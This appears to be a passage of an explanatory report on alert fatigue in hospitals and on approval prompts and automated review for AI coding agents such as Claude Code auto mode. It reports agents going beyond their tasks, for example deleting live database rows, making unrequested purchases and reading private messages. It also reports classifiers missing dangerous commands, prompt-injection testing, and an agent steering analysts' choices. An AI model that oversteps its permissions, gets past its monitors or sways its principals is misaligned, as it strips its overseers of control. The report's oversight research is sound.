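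People usually have to learn from experience how reliable an alarm is, which is slow when real events are rare. Someone who checks 20 of these alarms has a 70% chance of finding nothing wrong with any of them, and could easily conclude that the program is useless. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) suggests that people may respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be right (probability matching). Since 1.8% of the alarms here are right, they would respond to 1.8% of them. If they can't tell real alarms from false ones without checking, they would stop only one or two of the 100 dangerous actions, even though the program flagged 90.

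### Alarms at the bedside

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from patient monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. Monitors for the 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of which were silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 a day per occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

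Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 alarms about heart rhythm with the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. For instance, the movement of a patient brushing their teeth can look like a dangerous rhythm. One patient with a weak heart signal accounted for 45% of these alarms, so the overall figure may not be typical. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too. The false alarm rate also varied by type of alarm, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat.

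A correct alarm may not need a response either. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 502 were correct. One patient had 334 of those, and an implanted device quickly ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening.

Drew and her co-authors counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded to them. They do describe the widely reported death of a hospital patient after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

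*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly staff confirmed alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. The two busier departments had an alarm every 30 seconds on average. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, the estimated delay grew by less than a second for the most severe alarms and by about 21 seconds for the others.

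This is encouraging, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because staff had to silence severe alarms by hand at the bedside, whereas less severe ones stopped by themselves if the patient's readings returned to normal. Silencing an alarm also doesn't prove that anyone assessed the patient. The researchers could not tell which alarms were false. In interviews, staff disagreed about whether colleagues still reacted quickly to severe alarms, and one nurse compared the situation to the boy who cried wolf.

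### What an overridden drug alert means

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn about an allergy, a high dose or a harmful combination with another drug, but the doctor can usually override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. The rate doesn't seem to have fallen much since. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drug combinations and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%.

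These rates don't prove alert fatigue, though people often cite them as proof, because an override can be the right decision. For example, the patient may have taken both drugs safely for years. In a study by Weingart and colleagues, described in the 2006 review, doctors overrode 94% of alerts, and expert reviewers agreed with them in 95.6% of the cases where the alert itself was valid. In the studies that O'Sullivan and her colleagues reviewed, however, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies included patient outcomes.

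The research also lacks an agreed measure of alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave explicit criteria for whether fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. By that standard, a doctor who correctly overrides 95% of alerts throughout does not have alert fatigue, but would if they began to consistently miss the few that matter.

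In her thesis *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs (2009) came closer to observing how doctors decide. She asked 18 junior doctors to enter 36 orders under time pressure in a noisy room, without telling them she was studying alerts, and interviewed them right afterwards. They handled 30% of the alerts incorrectly, either doing the wrong thing or doing the right thing for the wrong reason. She judged that a quarter of the doctors had alert fatigue, and they admitted to simply clicking alerts away. When two alerts appeared on one screen, some doctors overrode the second without noticing it.

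Overriding an alert and planning to monitor the patient instead is safe only if someone does the monitoring. Van der Sijs followed 168 hospital patients whose doctors had overridden a warning that two drugs together might disturb the heart's rhythm. These patients should have had an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but only 33% had one within a month.

### Distrust, habituation and overload

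People may stop responding to alerts because they have learned that the alerts are usually wrong. They may also become habituated, noticing a repeated signal less and less even if it is accurate. Or they may be overloaded, with more alerts than they have time to consider. Making alerts more accurate should reduce distrust, and changing how they look should reduce habituation, but an overloaded person needs fewer alerts at a time.

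Ancker and her co-authors tried to separate some of these effects using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. Each year, the typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted 19% of them. The typical clinician also received about 1,000 drug alerts and accepted almost none.

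Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. This fits overload, but it could also happen without any loss of attention. A clinician who has time to act on only one reminder per visit would accept half of them if there were two and a third if there were three, a fall of 33%, however carefully they read each one. The clinicians' total numbers of patients and visits made no difference, but those totals are a poor measure of time pressure, because someone who works two days a week can be just as rushed on those days.

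About a quarter of reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Each increase of five percentage points in that share was also associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. Ancker and her co-authors used repeats as a rough substitute for false alarms because they could not check each of more than a million reminders. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats if they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. Isaac, Weissman and Davis (2009), in *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, found a stronger pattern for alerts about drug combinations. If the patient had taken the drug before, the odds that the clinician would accept the alert were 3% of the odds if the patient had not. Many of these clinicians may have been sticking to a decision they had already made for good reasons.

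The test for habituation was weaker. Ancker and her co-authors followed six new reminders, expecting acceptance to start high and then fall. It fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine by late in the season. But the clinicians had been receiving similar reminders for years, so they could have stopped reading reminders long before these six were introduced. Embi and Leonard, whom Ancker's team cites, found that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. That may be habituation, or doctors may have learned that the trial seldom suited their patients.

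Comparing different alerts in the same software gives better evidence for learned distrust. In a hospital study by Nightingale and colleagues, summarised by van der Sijs, doctors overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts and 85% of serious alerts about drug combinations. If the doctors had become numb to the software as a whole, they should have overridden both kinds at similar rates. Ray and her co-authors make the same argument about different override rates. Doctors seem to judge each kind of alert separately, though they may be wrong about which kinds they can ignore.

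Alerts can be less tiring when people distrust them. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because staff found them ineffective and didn't rely on them. In a survey that measured only fatigue, that answer would look like a good result.

The evidence for overload is strongest when messages arrive close together or people have to remember several at once. In a randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues, cited by Ancker and colleagues, health workers received public health messages by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week reduced the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. But the volume of alerts doesn't always matter. Bryant and colleagues found no correlation between the number of drug alerts doctors received and the share they overrode. Doctors who distrust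 an alert can dismiss it even if they receive few others.

### What the remedies did

The obvious remedy is to send fewer alerts. According to Ancker and her co-authors, Simpao and colleagues found that pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. That drop could have happened without pharmacists paying more attention. If they accept 70 of 1,000 alerts, they override 93%. If the hospital then removes 500 alerts that they always overrode, they accept 70 of the remaining 500, and the override rate falls to 86% even if no one reads more carefully. To find out whether attention improved, researchers would have to compare responses to the same important alerts before and after the change.

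*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) studied a larger reduction, of about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month. In its survey, 55% of doctors admitted to dismissing alerts unread. The reduction did not significantly change what doctors prescribed. It spared them interruptions without obvious harm, but this result gives no sign that they paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

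In her hospital, van der Sijs added a line at the top of each drug-combination alert saying how serious the risk was. Overrides unexpectedly rose from 10.8% to 12.8% of all orders. They rose least for the most serious alerts (6%) and most for the medium ones (25%), so doctors may have used the labels to decide which alerts they could skip. Of the 42 doctors who answered a questionnaire, 62% found the labels useful. The rise is hard to interpret, because overrides per order also increase if more orders trigger an alert, and some doctors may have overridden the alert but monitored the patient more closely.

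The Swedish study came closest of these hospital studies to testing a change in appearance. Its severe alarms differed from the others in both sound and urgency, so the fast response to them could be due to either or both.

Better targeting seems more promising in principle, since it removes the false alarms that cause distrust. Drew and her co-authors describe a patient with an irregular heart rhythm that the staff already knew about, whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute when the alarm limit was 130. The patient set off 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising the limit to 150 and turning the rhythm alarm into a silent message would have prevented many of them. They also found that 91% of alarms about one sign of poor blood flow to the heart lasted less than a minute, although the medical criterion requires the sign to last at least a minute. Waiting a minute before sounding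 the alarm would have removed all of these short alarms but delayed the rest by a minute. Neither change was tested in an experiment. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed the measures that hospitals have tried and found that the benefits varied and that it was unclear which worked best or for how long.

Accurate alerts may also be ignored. In a randomised trial across 38 clinics, *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches* tested an alert that helped doctors diagnose and treat headaches. Among 1,355 patients whose records the researchers checked, 54% had the kind of headache the alert was for, compared with 1.8% in the earlier example. Yet doctors acted on only 11% of the alerts, and patients' headaches were no better than in clinics without the alert. Some doctors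 complained that it disrupted their work. The hospital clinicians interviewed in 2026 likewise said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else.

Removing alerts risks removing some that are real. After complaints about the heart-rhythm warnings, the national drug database in the Netherlands made its rules more specific. Van der Sijs applied the new rules to 49 patients who had triggered the old warning and had an electrocardiogram both before and after it. The new rules would have produced 53% fewer alerts but identified only 47% of the patients at risk, about as well as deleting 53% of the alerts at random. The rules took account of the drugs but not of other risk factors such as age, sex and potassium levels, so they couldn't separate the patients at risk from the rest. The exact figures are uncertain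 with so few patients, but her hospital decided not to adopt the change.

Asking experts which alerts to remove doesn't easily solve this problem. Van der Sijs showed 24 doctors and pharmacists the alerts that staff overrode most often. Most of them wanted to turn some off, but no more than 13 of the 24 agreed to remove any one alert for the whole hospital. Some thought an alert was unnecessary because everyone knew about the risk, but people often make mistakes because they are distracted rather than because they don't know the risk. Others feared that colleagues in other departments would need the warning.

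### A model of people who switch off

*When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) treats attention as something an AI adviser can use up. In their model, a person makes a series of decisions. Without help, the person is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Before each decision, the AI can either give advice, which is always correct, or stay silent. The person follows the advice with probability θ, which represents how engaged they are, and otherwise decides alone.

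Engagement (θ) changes with experience. If the AI gives advice when the person would have been right anyway, θ falls to θ(1 − η), where η sets how fast people adjust. If the advice prevents a mistake, or if the person makes a mistake with or without advice available, θ rises to θ + (1 − θ)η. If the AI stays silent and the person is right, θ doesn't change.

With η at 0.3, five redundant pieces of advice reduce engagement from 1 to 0.17. If an unfamiliar situation comes next, the person has only a 42% chance of getting it right, whereas a fully engaged person would certainly follow the correct advice. The best policy therefore accounts for how each piece of advice affects the person's response to later advice. The AI can't observe engagement directly, so it makes an estimate from the situation and the person's past results, then compares the likely outcomes of speaking and staying silent over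 the next several decisions.

| Correct decisions in simulations | Advice at chosen times | Always advice | Never advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration with 100 decisions | 91% | 85% | 77% |
| Systematic comparison, same settings | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| People adjust more slowly (η = 0.1) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| People are right only 80% of the time in familiar situations | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |

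In the systematic comparison, which is a better guide than the more striking illustration, carefully timed advice did only three percentage points better than constant advice. This advantage disappears if people often make mistakes in familiar situations, because then little of the advice is redundant.

No people took part, so the results follow from the model's assumptions, some of which are generous. The model assumes the advice is never wrong, so it covers redundant warnings but not false alarms. It also assumes that people know what they would have done without the advice, and that they regain interest as soon as they make a mistake, whereas the owner of the database might not discover a mistake for weeks. Finally, it counts every mistake the same, so it can't justify staying silent before an irreversible action just because the owner usually gets such decisions right.

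### How far this applies to an agent's requests

An approval prompt resembles a drug alert. It interrupts someone who is trying to do something else, looks much the same each time, usually concerns something harmless, and disappears with one click. Prompts triggered by a type of action may have an even worse ratio of harmless to important ones than the monitoring program in the earlier example. If the agent has to ask before every database command, its prompts will cover every dangerous command, but if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the owner will also see 999 harmless prompts for each one that matters.

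The hospital evidence on repeated alerts also seems relevant. An owner who has let the agent read a folder will probably learn little from being asked again about the next file. The agent can avoid that prompt by remembering the answer, but it has to define "the same action" narrowly. Permission to delete temporary files shouldn't cover deleting the old database, just as a drug combination that was safe last year may be dangerous once a patient's kidneys begin to fail.

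A drug alert questions an order that the doctor has just written and understands, so the doctor may have good reasons to override it, whereas an agent's owner didn't choose the agent's command and may not know what it does. Doctors also receive thousands of alerts over several years, so their habits may be stronger than those of someone who uses an agent twice a week. But when a doctor ignores an alert, a pharmacist may check the order later, while the owner may have nobody else to check the command.

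Ignoring an approval prompt also has different consequences from ignoring a hospital alarm. The agent waits for an answer, which is usually safe but delays the migration, whereas the patient's condition continues to take its course. The delay gives the owner a reason to press "allow" quickly, and the nurse has no similar reason to rush. The alert at 6:40 is closer to the hospital case, because the agent kept copying whether or not anyone read the alert.

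## Do people catch dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval?

The approval prompt at 8:45 protects the customer records only if the owner would refuse when something is wrong, such as when some records never reached the new database. In three experiments from 2026, how often people refused when they should have ranged from 14% to 76%, depending mostly on what they expected and what the prompt showed them.

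### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of the three studies. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested the same commands in auto mode, where an AI model separate from the agent's decides whether an action may go ahead.

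The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
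| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so they were less likely to refuse a command when their refusal would have made a difference. People might do better if they saw only the doubtful commands, without dozens of routine ones.

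Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this drop, but so could differences between the people tested early and those tested late. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic doesn't report what determined when it appeared. The late group may have included more people who click quickly, since they get through more prompts. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

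The testers also had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs, the environment existed only for the study, and a destructive command wouldn't have harmed them. The owner of the customer database would presumably pause before approving a deletion. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents stopping less often for approval, so someone else should repeat the experiment. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

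### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic argues that real users are inattentive too, because they approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. But like the override rates for drug alerts, this figure doesn't prove inattention, since the company accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Fatigue can't explain every high approval rate, because an automated reviewer for OpenAI's Codex approved 713 of 720 actions, or 99% (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

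People's settings are better evidence that they don't want to answer approval prompts. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with these prompts switched off, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text commands that can do almost anything on a computer. Without automated review, many of these people would probably have no review.

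Anthropic contrasts the 3% of single actions that users reject with the 39% of plans. This difference doesn't establish that people read plans more carefully, because a plan contains more to object to. If people had a 3% chance of objecting to each action, independently of the others, they would object to something in 39% of 16-action plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a revision while it is still easy to change course. The figures do suggest that a plan is an efficient place to ask for approval, since one request can bring out objections that would otherwise take sixteen requests.

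People may not judge a plan independently either. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, describes an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four choices of method, the researchers picked one of two reasonable options at random and told the agent to favour it. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they had already said they preferred the other option, they switched 60% of the time. Switching wasn't a mistake, since both options were reasonable, but an owner who accepts a plan for the migration may be accepting the agent's argument for it rather than checking the plan against what they know.

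### People who are looking for something to refuse

Refusal rates were much higher in two smaller experiments in which unwanted actions were common.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. For a second group, a model had already approved eight of the 11 legitimate actions, so people reviewed only the other three and the seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of the seven. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten didn't make people more careful, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

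A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that those rules sent back to them. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than the first group after statistical adjustment. That gap is less certain because some members joined in a later round without random assignment. Choosing "ask" only postponed the decision, and these people were no stricter when they had to make it.

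Some of the approvals were probably sensible. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't asked for but many travellers would welcome. Yan measured whether people kept the agent to its instructions, not whether they would notice a command that destroys their files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied what the approval prompt showed. The study divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups, and each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. For example, a user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoices.

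| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

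Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points over the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Each version failed in 7 of 30 cases when the violation depended on a link across several steps.

Half of the requests these volunteers judged were unsafe, a far higher share than any owner will see, which probably made them suspicious. Their figures are better for comparing prompts than for predicting how many dangerous actions people would stop at work. Even so, they refused 45% of unsafe requests with the most basic prompt, so 13.6% can't be a fixed limit on human attention.

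Uninformative prompts also appear in reports of failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports don't show how often similar prompts worked well, but even a careful user can't tell from a script's name what it will delete.

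For the migration, the equivalent of the short description is "Delete customers_old?" If the request were instead "This deletes the only copy of 4 records that are missing from the new database", the owner would see a reason to refuse without having to search for one.

### How automated review changes the returns

Automated review moves most of these decisions from people to software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version in which the agent could, without review, read and search files and make edits inside the project folder, which people can inspect and undo later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the folder, went to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. A quick, deliberately cautious first stage flagged actions, and a second stage reasoned about those at more length. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff,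 the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and 0.4% were still blocked after the second.

A block doesn't always bring a person back into the work. The agent usually tries another approach, or else it asks, as it does after a person refuses an action. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If there is no one to ask, it stops instead.

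At the 0.4% rate, the classifier would wrongly block about one of the migration's 200 actions, and it would take around 5,000 actions to reach twenty wrongful blocks. The fallback rule should therefore rarely interrupt people because of false alarms alone, unless the agent keeps retrying an action that the classifier wrongly rejects. The rule mainly catches an agent that keeps trying to get past a real boundary.

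Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent could work freely. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The automated reviewer denied seven of them. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three. The ratio will vary with the work and how restrictive the sandbox is, but a drop from 720 interruptions to three is large enough that each one can take more of a person's time. Hossain and colleagues' fullest prompt took 17 seconds longer to answer than their shortest, which would add more than three hours over 720 prompts but less than a minute over three.

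Claude Code also works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). This figure measures convenience, since the average would also rise if the agent kept working when it should have been stopped. Vorwerck, who writes for Anthropic, also interviewed staff at three customers, including the software company Gusto, where a team found that roughly 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included a block.

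By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while non-interactive runs started in manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Experienced users had increasingly chosen auto-approval themselves, but a new user now starts with most approvals delegated and has to switch modes to make those decisions.

### What automated review misses

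Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 11%. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped. These test sets differ too much to rank the products or predict how many harmful actions would get through in ordinary use.

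In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from the 52 real cases, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the person had consented. If the database's owner had written "tidy up when you're done", a classifier might treat that as permission to delete the old database.

The problem is harder when the person did ask for the action. In the version that Anthropic describes, the classifier reads the person's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier with its explanations, and Anthropic found that the classifier was worse at spotting agents that overstepped when it read the omitted text too. In this case, the classifier could see that the owner had asked at 5 p.m. for the old database to be deleted once everything had moved, but it couldn't see the record counts,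 which are tool results. It could therefore approve the deletion at 8:45 while four records were still missing.

Auto mode has since gained some of this context. For instance, it now checks what unsaved code changes exist before a command that could discard them. This helps prevent a known kind of loss in software projects, but a company's own data would need separate checks.

Interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that software practitioners want a permission system to do more than let them approve or reject an action. They also care whether the action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

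Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

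Users chose their own mode, so this comparison is observational. If people switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if approvals work well. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and 63 cases of serious harm, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions. Serious harm would then make up 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto sessions, even though the two modes were equally harmful. The result fits the experiment, but it can't confirm that auto mode caused the difference.

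The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe and thinks automated review is better. But he objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic had made 720 such attempts against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, the attacks worked only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, or less than once in 720 attempts, so the test could show almost nothing about how much protection the automated check added.

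Willison would rather run agents without access to data and tools that could do harm. In the migration, the owner could give the agent an account that can read the old database but not delete it. No classifier or tired person could then approve the deletion by mistake, though the owner would have to come back and delete the database themselves.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems a business depends on. Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed already do this. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure, and a manager at the health technology company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The recommendation is compatible with manual review's poor results in the experiment if the person reads a few important prompts with the evidence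 in front of them, which the testers were not doing. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

### What European law will require

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Those responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. The article doesn't require human approval of every action, and a 14% detection rate would be weak evidence that such approval was effective.

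The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets Article 14 to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products subject to other EU legislation. Moving a small company's customer records would probably not count as high-risk, so the owner and the companies that make the agent would still decide when it should ask the owner.

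## When should an agent stop and ask, and do current models choose well?

The harness makes the agent stop before it deletes the old database at 8:45, but nothing makes it stop at 5:10, when it finds 600 customers with two addresses each. The agent has to judge whether the doubt is worth a few minutes of the owner's time. It makes many such judgements in a four-hour job, and the owner sees only the ones that end in a question.

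### Horvitz's thresholds

In 1999, Horvitz worked out a rule for this kind of judgement in LookOut, a program that read the email a person had just opened and offered to add a meeting to their calendar. A classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated how likely the person was to want this. Based on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the person, or filled in an appointment without asking.

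Each option can turn out well or badly, depending on what the person wants. Horvitz gives every combination a utility between 0 and 1. These values are invented:

| | Person wants a meeting | Person doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the person wants a meeting, the expected utility of filling in the appointment is 1.0p + 0.2(1 − p). The utilities for the other rows are calculated the same way. At a probability of 50%, acting scores 0.60, asking 0.85 and doing nothing 0.70, so LookOut should ask. The best option changes where the top two score the same, so with these values LookOut should do nothing below 29%, ask between 29% and 86%, and act above 86%.

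The thresholds depend on the person's situation. Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a rushed person loses more if help doesn't come, which lowers it. A question is also more disruptive when someone is concentrating. If this lowers the two utilities for asking to 0.8 and 0.6, LookOut should ask only between 50% and 67%.

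Horvitz also tried to make wrong guesses less disruptive. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. If the person ignored its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared. He reports no comparison of people with and without these thresholds, so the paper describes a method without showing that it helped users.

### The expected-loss rule

An agent halfway through a job can seldom do nothing. It either acts on its best guess or asks, so the rule becomes simpler. It should ask when

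(1 − p) × L > c

Here p is the probability that the guess is right, L is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of asking. The left side is the expected loss. Suppose the agent is 95% sure of two things, and a question costs three minutes:

| | Wrong file name | Wrong mass email |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | 2 minutes | 5 hours |
| Expected loss | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 minutes | 0.05 × 300 = 15 minutes |
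| Cost of asking | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Decision | Proceed | Ask |

The agent is equally confident in both cases, so an instruction such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" would lead it to make the wrong decision about the email. It would also produce needless questions about file names. Even an agent with no idea what to call the file shouldn't ask, because a wrong name, even if guaranteed, would be less of a problem than the interruption.

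The same formula gives the smallest mistake worth a three-minute question:

| Chance the guess is right | Ask if a mistake would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour |
| 99% | 5 hours |
| 99.9% | 50 hours |

The value of information is the expected improvement in the result from learning an answer before acting. It equals the expected loss from guessing only if the answer is certain to correct a wrong guess. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the newer address is the right one for the 600 customers, and a mistake would take 30 minutes to repair. The expected loss is six minutes, so a question that takes three minutes is worth asking if the owner is sure to know the answer. If the owner doesn't know either and would reply "the newer one, I suppose", the answer changes nothing and its value is zero. If there is an even chance that the owner knows,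 the value is three minutes, the same as the time the question takes.

The agent may also be able to find the answer without asking. Reading last month's invoices might settle most of the addresses and take none of the owner's time. The agent should therefore compare asking with both guessing and looking for the answer itself.

### Irreversible actions and false confidence

A mistake can do enormous damage when an action is irreversible. If deleting the old database destroyed records that would take 400 hours to recreate, the agent would have to be more than 99.98% sure the deletion was safe before skipping a three-minute question. No agent can estimate its own reliability that precisely for a situation it meets once. Requiring the agent to always ask before deleting is therefore safer than having it calculate whether to ask.

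Often the agent can change the action instead of asking. If it renames the old database and leaves it in place for a month, a mistake might take five minutes to undo. Even at 80% confidence, the expected loss is only one minute, so the agent can carry on. This is similar to LookOut's week view, where the agent does a little less than it could so that a wrong guess does little harm.

The formula also assumes that the agent is well calibrated, meaning that when it reports 95% confidence, it is right 95% of the time. If it is right only 80% of the time, it will still decide correctly about the file name and the email, because those cases are far from the threshold. But when a mistake would lose between 15 minutes and an hour, the agent will proceed when it should have asked. When a mistake would lose more time than that, smaller errors in confidence matter. An agent that reports 99.5% confidence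 about the mass email calculates an expected loss of 1.5 minutes and sends it. If its real accuracy is 95%, the expected loss is 15 minutes.

An underconfident agent asks too often. If it reports 80% confidence when it is right 99% of the time, it will ask needlessly whenever a mistake would waste between 15 minutes and five hours.

Failing to notice that it could be wrong is a more serious problem for an agent than either of these. If it reads day-first dates as month-first without considering the other reading, it has no probability to put in the formula, so it acts as if it were certain.

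### Why the value of an answer changes during a job

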